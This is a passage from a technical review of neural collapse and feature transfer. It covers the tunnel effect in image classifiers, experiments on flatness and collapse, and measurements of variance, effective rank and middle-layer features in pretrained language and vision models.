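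Harun, Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results. The number of source classes had the largest influence on the share retained, followed by augmentation, and the choice between convolutional networks and vision transformers had the least. To separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the amount of data, they kept the training set at 10,000 images and divided it among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700, while keeping 100 classes, had a relatively small effect.

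Image resolution had a small effect on the share retained (a delta of 0.198 between images 32 and 224 pixels wide). It had a large effect (0.625) on the product of source and target accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from each. Higher resolution therefore seems to improve the features in general more than it prevents loss in the final layers.

The same distinction matters for depth. The 17-layer VGG retained 20 points less than the 11-layer one, but the second measure fell only from 0.28 to 0.25. A deeper network can lose a larger share of its best accuracy partly because its best layer is better. Someone choosing between two backbones needs to compare the accuracy of the layers they would use rather than the share retained.

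Harun, Lee and colleagues also repeated an experiment from the original work on the tunnel effect, which had found that an old task was easier to recover without the tunnel. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others. After retraining on the first task, the early layers saved after the second task reached 45.6% accuracy alone and 51.4% with the tunnel saved after the first task. With larger images, the figures were 52.5% and 57.2%. The original experiment used five CIFAR-10 classes per task, so later layers may be more useful when the task is harder.

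These results show that training conditions affect how much transferable information late layers lose, but not that neural collapse is the mechanism. Augmentation, for example, weakens collapse but also teaches a network to ignore changes in framing, which could help on any dataset. Harun, Lee and colleagues plot five classes in two networks to illustrate the compression, but their statistical analysis includes no measure of collapse.

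### Good source accuracy without collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, manipulated collapse more directly to test whether a network needs it to generalize. Generalizing here means classifying new images of the network's source classes.

They first studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Because of this delay, they could separate changes that accompany memorization from those that accompany generalization. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Collapse was already increasing while the network was memorizing, but relative flatness changed sharply only around the time the network began to generalize.

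Relative flatness describes how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly, adjusted for the size of the weights. For the last layer and a single image, Han and colleagues compute it as

‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − Σ p_c²), summed over all classes c

where W is the classifier's weight matrix, h the features and p_c the predicted probabilities. Lower values mean a flatter solution. The last factor is zero when the network is certain of one class and 0.9 when it considers ten classes equally likely.

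They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that favoured a high total CDNV over pairs of classes. The features became steadily less collapsed, but validation accuracy stayed at around 78%, about the same as in ordinary training. This is good evidence that collapse is not necessary for generalization in that setting. When the loss instead favoured high values of the flatness measure, accuracy fell to about 60%.

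The penalty on collapse worked at only one of the five strengths tested. At ten times that strength, training became unstable, and at weaker settings the penalty had little or no effect. Adding data augmentation and adapting the network to small images raised accuracy to 94%, but the penalty then no longer made the features less collapsed, so the result comes from a fairly weak classifier.

The evidence for flatness is harder to interpret. As the formula shows, a loss that favours high values also favours uncertain predictions and large weights, which could lower accuracy by themselves. Accuracy recovered when Han and colleagues removed this term, but they also raised the learning rate and added weight decay at the same time. They prove that a fully collapsed network becomes flat as further training enlarges its class scores, which could explain why collapse and flatness often appear together.

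These experiments do not establish how collapse affects transfer, because they did not test the features on new tasks. The CIFAR-10 result shows that researchers can change the degree of collapse while keeping source accuracy nearly constant. To test transfer, they could fit probes for other datasets to the same pairs of networks.

The less collapsed network would not necessarily transfer better, because a penalty can add variation unrelated to what the images show. This probably happened in Xu and Liu's similarity-penalty experiments.

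### How to isolate the effect of collapse

A cleaner experiment would start with three copies of one partly trained network and continue training only the last block of each, with the same images, optimizer, normalization and number of steps. One copy would get a penalty that raises the variance within classes, another a penalty that lowers it, and the third no penalty. The copies would have the same depth, training time and earlier layers, so none of these could explain differences in their results.

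A penalty can also affect transfer just by disturbing training. To check for this, a fourth copy would get the same penalty, computed on random groups of images instead of the real classes. If spreading out random groups improves transfer just as much, variance within classes does not explain the improvement.

The experiment should also separate variability collapse from dimensional collapse. One penalty could increase the variation within classes only along the directions that separate the class means, which raises NC1 without adding dimensions. Another could increase it only in the remaining directions, which adds dimensions but leaves the pseudo-inverse version of NC1 unchanged. Comparing the two would show which kind of collapse has the larger effect on linear-probe accuracy.

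Other ways of changing collapse could serve as a check, since the same change in NC1 should have a similar effect on transfer however researchers produce it. Existing methods each have a drawback:

- Lee and colleagues controlled the variance within classes through the weight of a label-free loss, but that loss also teaches the network to recognize altered copies of an image, which could help by itself.
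- The mixture of coupled and decoupled weight decay that Zhao and colleagues tested mainly affects the arrangement of the class means and their alignment with the classifier, and they did not test transfer.
- Sciandra and colleagues cut between 35% and 94% of the parameters by removing later layers during training. Probes on these shortened networks would show whether the removed layers had harmed transfer, but removing them also changes the depth.

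The experiment would need repeated runs because the expected effect is small. If average transfer error had a standard deviation of one point between runs, five runs of each version would give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two versions. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as the 2.7 points from entropy regularization, but not an effect of half a point. The target tasks should include subclasses of the source classes as well as unfamiliar classes. The theoretical case for harm is strongest for subclasses, and none of the eight datasets in the VGG17 experiments was chosen to test them.

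## Whether large pretrained models face the same limit

Nearly all the evidence on collapse and transfer comes from image classifiers trained for many epochs on 10 to 1,000 classes. Many of the backbones people reuse today are much larger and learn from other tasks. Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and large vision models often learn to match images with captions. The limit of K − 1 directions hardly applies to such models, and pretrained language models are far from neural collapse. Even so, their last layer often does not give the best features.

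### What changes in large models

Predicting the next token is a classification task with one class for each token in the vocabulary. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears, and language modelling violates all of them: few enough classes for a simplex ETF to fit into the feature space, classes of equal size, unambiguous labels, and training well past zero error.

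When there are more classes than features, variability collapse no longer forces dimensional collapse. In language models, each token in the vocabulary is a class, so classes far outnumber features. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 features, or about 31 tokens per feature.

Short training weakens the case for variability collapse in language models. The convexity argument describes the end point of training, but most language models make only a few passes over their data and never reach the terminal phase. A model that sees each text once also cannot adjust its features to individual examples. Each training text is in effect a new input, and Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found that image classifiers do not collapse on new inputs.

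The same text can be followed by different tokens, which changes what would collapse. Wu and Papyan used TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, in which more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of these continue with a comma. Identical contexts get identical features, so some examples of the comma class must share their features with examples of other classes. The convexity argument still works, but the contexts that merge are now those with the same probabilities for every next token. If a comma follows one context 75% of the time and another 99% of the time, the model needs different features for them, even when a comma follows both. This collapse would discard much less information than merging all dogs into one point.

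Models that learn from captions have no fixed classes. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a vision model with 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.4 billion captioned images with a contrastive loss. Captions can name a particular car model, so the loss rewards distinctions absent from ImageNet labels. Without any labelled images from Stanford Cars, the model correctly identifies 94.7% of the images in that dataset, compared with 60.3% for a linear probe on Kornblith and colleagues' softmax features. It is also far larger and saw far more data, so captions alone cannot explain the difference. Nor can short training, because the model saw 86 billion samples, or about 16 passes over the data. In vision models trained without labels, Luthra and colleagues likewise found that variance shrinks mainly along the directions that separate classes.

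### Collapse in small artificial languages

Ambiguity may protect language models less than it seems. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that long contexts almost never occur twice, so the training data usually contain a single continuation for each, as in image classification. A model with enough capacity could in principle memorize every continuation and collapse.

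One experiment used transformers trained on small artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs consists of an identification number, a shade of one of two colours, and a variant of one of four shapes. The model has to predict the colour and shape, such as "red circle", so there are eight possible labels. After 30 epochs, the features of the largest model reflected the shared attributes, so red circles were closer to red squares than to blue squares. By 10,000 epochs, this structure had weakened, and the features had moved towards the equal spacing of neural collapse. The shift was stronger in larger models.

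Transformers and next-token prediction don't rule out collapse. But collapse took thousands of passes over 800 examples, and a language model trained for only a few passes over trillions of tokens is probably much closer to the early stage of that process.

### Early measurements on language models

Wu and Papyan made the first broad measurements. They trained 230 language models on TinyStories, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, 64 to 1,024 features, and one to ten epochs of training. The data contained 29,233 different tokens. As models grew and trained for longer, variance within classes fell relative to the distance between classes, and the class means spread more evenly over a sphere. The classifier's predictions also matched the nearest-class-mean rule more often. All three trends accompanied lower validation loss. The classifier's weights did not align with the class means (NC3).

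The trend in within-class variance is less certain than it looks, because Wu and Papyan modified the CDNV to divide by the fourth power of the distance between class means instead of the square. They did this to give more weight to classes that are hard to tell apart. As a result, multiplying every feature by ten lowers the measure a hundredfold without changing the arrangement. If each feature keeps the same scale, squared distances grow in proportion to the number of features, so going from 64 to 1,024 features lowers the measure 16-fold by itself.

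*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that an earlier version had this problem. It used a measure of this form and found a 145-fold improvement with scale in the Pythia models, but a factor of 64 came only from the increase in features from 512 to 4,096. With the standard CDNV, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one small model, changing only the order of the training data, to separate collapse from model size. Within-class variance explained 19% of the variation in validation loss, with a p-value of 0.049, which is weak evidence because they tested seven measures. The even spread of the class means and the agreement with the nearest-mean rule each explained 49%, with p-values below 0.001. These results concern loss on the pretraining task, and they did not test the features on other tasks.

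### How much variance pretrained language models keep

Abrahao measured next-to-last-layer features on Wikipedia text in 14 public models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their mean features and split the total variance into three parts: variation among contexts with the same next token, differences between tokens of one category, and differences between categories. The last column of the table gives the first part divided by the sum of the other two, which is the ratio-of-traces version of NC1, weighted by how often each token occurs.

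| Model | Same next token (%) | Tokens within a category (%) | Between categories (%) | NC1 (ratio of traces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 3.6 | 27.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |

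For comparison, this ratio was 1.87 for Kornblith and colleagues' softmax network on ImageNet, with features rescaled to unit length. Most of the variance in these language models is therefore within categories, and neural collapse would remove it. This variance does not shrink consistently with model size. GPT-2 XL is an outlier whose category means lie almost along one line.

The measures did not simply follow performance during training either. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to about 6%, and then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. In OLMo-2-1B, from another model family, the share was 20% after 1 billion training tokens, 8% after 21 billion and 11% after 4 trillion. Validation loss improved throughout. The categories were most collapsed early in training, whereas in image classifiers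 they are most collapsed late in training.

### An information floor

Abrahao argues that some of this variance has to remain because the model needs it to choose between similar tokens. Take a category of two tokens, such as "he" and "she". Let q be the average probability of "he" when the choice is between these two, I the information that the context gives about the choice, and R the largest allowed distance between the two tokens' weight vectors. Then

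variance within the category ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

If both words are equally common and the context always determines which one is correct, I is ln 2, or 0.69, and the variance must be at least 2.8/R². If the context gives no information, the lower bound is zero. The bound exists because a linear classifier can change the relative probabilities of two tokens only if the features move along the difference between the tokens' weight vectors.

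The theorem rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It sets a lower bound on the variance within a category, but that variance includes the distance between the "he" mean and the "she" mean. The bound could therefore still hold if all contexts for "he" shared one point and all contexts for "she" shared another, which would be full neural collapse for both tokens.

The measurements fit this narrower reading. In four models, categories in which the choice of token depended more on context had token means further apart. The rank correlations were 0.58 to 0.85 in all groupings with more than ten categories. Total variance within a category showed no consistent relation to this dependence on context. The floor therefore helps explain the second column of the table but not the first, which is by far the largest. Ambiguity, short training, and the need to represent many possible continuations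 are more likely explanations for the first column.

### Effective rank during pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the effective rank of last-layer features in OLMo-2 and Pythia models. The rank dropped quickly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. During this second fall, the models became markedly better at answering factual questions.

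A small linear model reproduced the final fall in dimensionality only when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer features than classes. Dimensional compression in language models may therefore have a different cause from the K − 1 limit.

Representations with a low effective rank can also hold useful information in the directions with little variance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. The model's knowledge was spread over many directions with little variance, which contribute little to an effective rank computed from eigenvalues.

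### Why middle layers often give better features

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying, clustering and comparing texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words; and Mamba, which does not use attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain was 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best layer after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, but a gain of 16 points is too large to come from selection alone.

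This resembles the tunnel effect in image classifiers, but collapse is an unlikely cause. Abrahao's results show that features near the output still vary greatly among contexts with the same next token. Skean and colleagues also found that Pythia compresses the features of tokens within a text most in its middle layers, where transfer is often best. If compression were the problem, those layers should transfer worse.

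Specialization explains the pattern better than collapse does. The last layer has to arrange its features so that a linear classifier can predict the next token, and the topic or tone of a whole text matters there only if it affects that token. Zhao and colleagues saw a related difference in their artificial languages, where the geometry of the labels was generally strongest near the output and shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers. Collapse is an extreme form of specialization, but a layer can also rearrange its features for one task without losing variance or dimensions.

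Results from vision models are mixed. Skean and colleagues trained ImageNet probes on the layers of five vision transformers. Accuracy rose up to the last layer in a supervised ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. It peaked in the middle layers only in AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image. The researchers conclude that next-step prediction causes the mid-layer peak. However, ImageNet is a poor test of transfer for the supervised ViT, because such models are usually trained on ImageNet labels.

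*Perception Encoder* is also evidence against that conclusion. Its model matches images with captions and does not predict a next step, yet its best features for general use lie in intermediate layers. Its output works very well for the task the model was trained on, reaching 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet from class names alone. This again suggests specialization, although neither study tests that explanation directly. A direct test would keep the model fixed and vary how closely its pretraining task matches the new one. Bordes and colleagues did this for projectors and found that the earlier layer's advantage shrank as the tasks became more alike.

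### Low-dimensional attention outputs

Attention outputs in transformers use noticeably fewer directions than they could. Each transformer block contains an attention layer, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feedforward network. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, the running feature vector that passes from block to block. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that attention outputs in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the feedforward outputs and the residual stream.

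The difference also affects predictions. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the directions of the attention output were enough to recover 99% of the performance lost by removing that output. The feedforward output and the residual stream needed more than 95% of their directions. Wang and colleagues attribute the attention output's low rank largely to the matrix that combines the outputs of the separate attention heads, which shrinks some directions much more than others.

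This is a mild form of dimensional collapse, since 60% of 4,096 is still about 2,460 directions. The collapse is in what each layer adds to the residual stream, whereas people who reuse a language model normally take features from the stream itself, which stays close to full rank. Wang and colleagues address the practical problem this causes in interpretability, where the unused directions leave many units inactive in sparse autoencoders, networks that break features down into simpler parts.

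### Effective rank after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions. If this training removed directions from the features, it could make the model harder to adapt later. Li and colleagues measured effective rank through three stages of this training in Tülu 3.1, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and during direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

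Skean and colleagues measured a related property, the spread of token features within a text. Adapting Llama 3 without labels to produce text features increased this spread, but an additional supervised phase reduced it below its original level.

The model's answers became less varied as the rank dropped during reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps, the model did better than its predecessor on a set of competition mathematics problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but worse when it had 256. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for repeating answers that already work, which could reduce variety even if the rank did not drop.

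A higher rank did not guarantee easier adaptation either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on two instruction datasets. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank and fitted the first dataset better, but the win rate of models tuned on that dataset against models tuned on the second fell from 14% to 9%. Later checkpoints had also trained for longer, so rank may not be responsible for these changes.

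None of these experiments directly tests whether a loss of rank harms later adaptation, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. A direct test would fine-tune copies of the model from before and after each training stage on the same new tasks, with the same data and number of steps. Because each stage also changes much else about the model, the test would also need a copy trained through the same stage with a penalty to keep its rank from falling.
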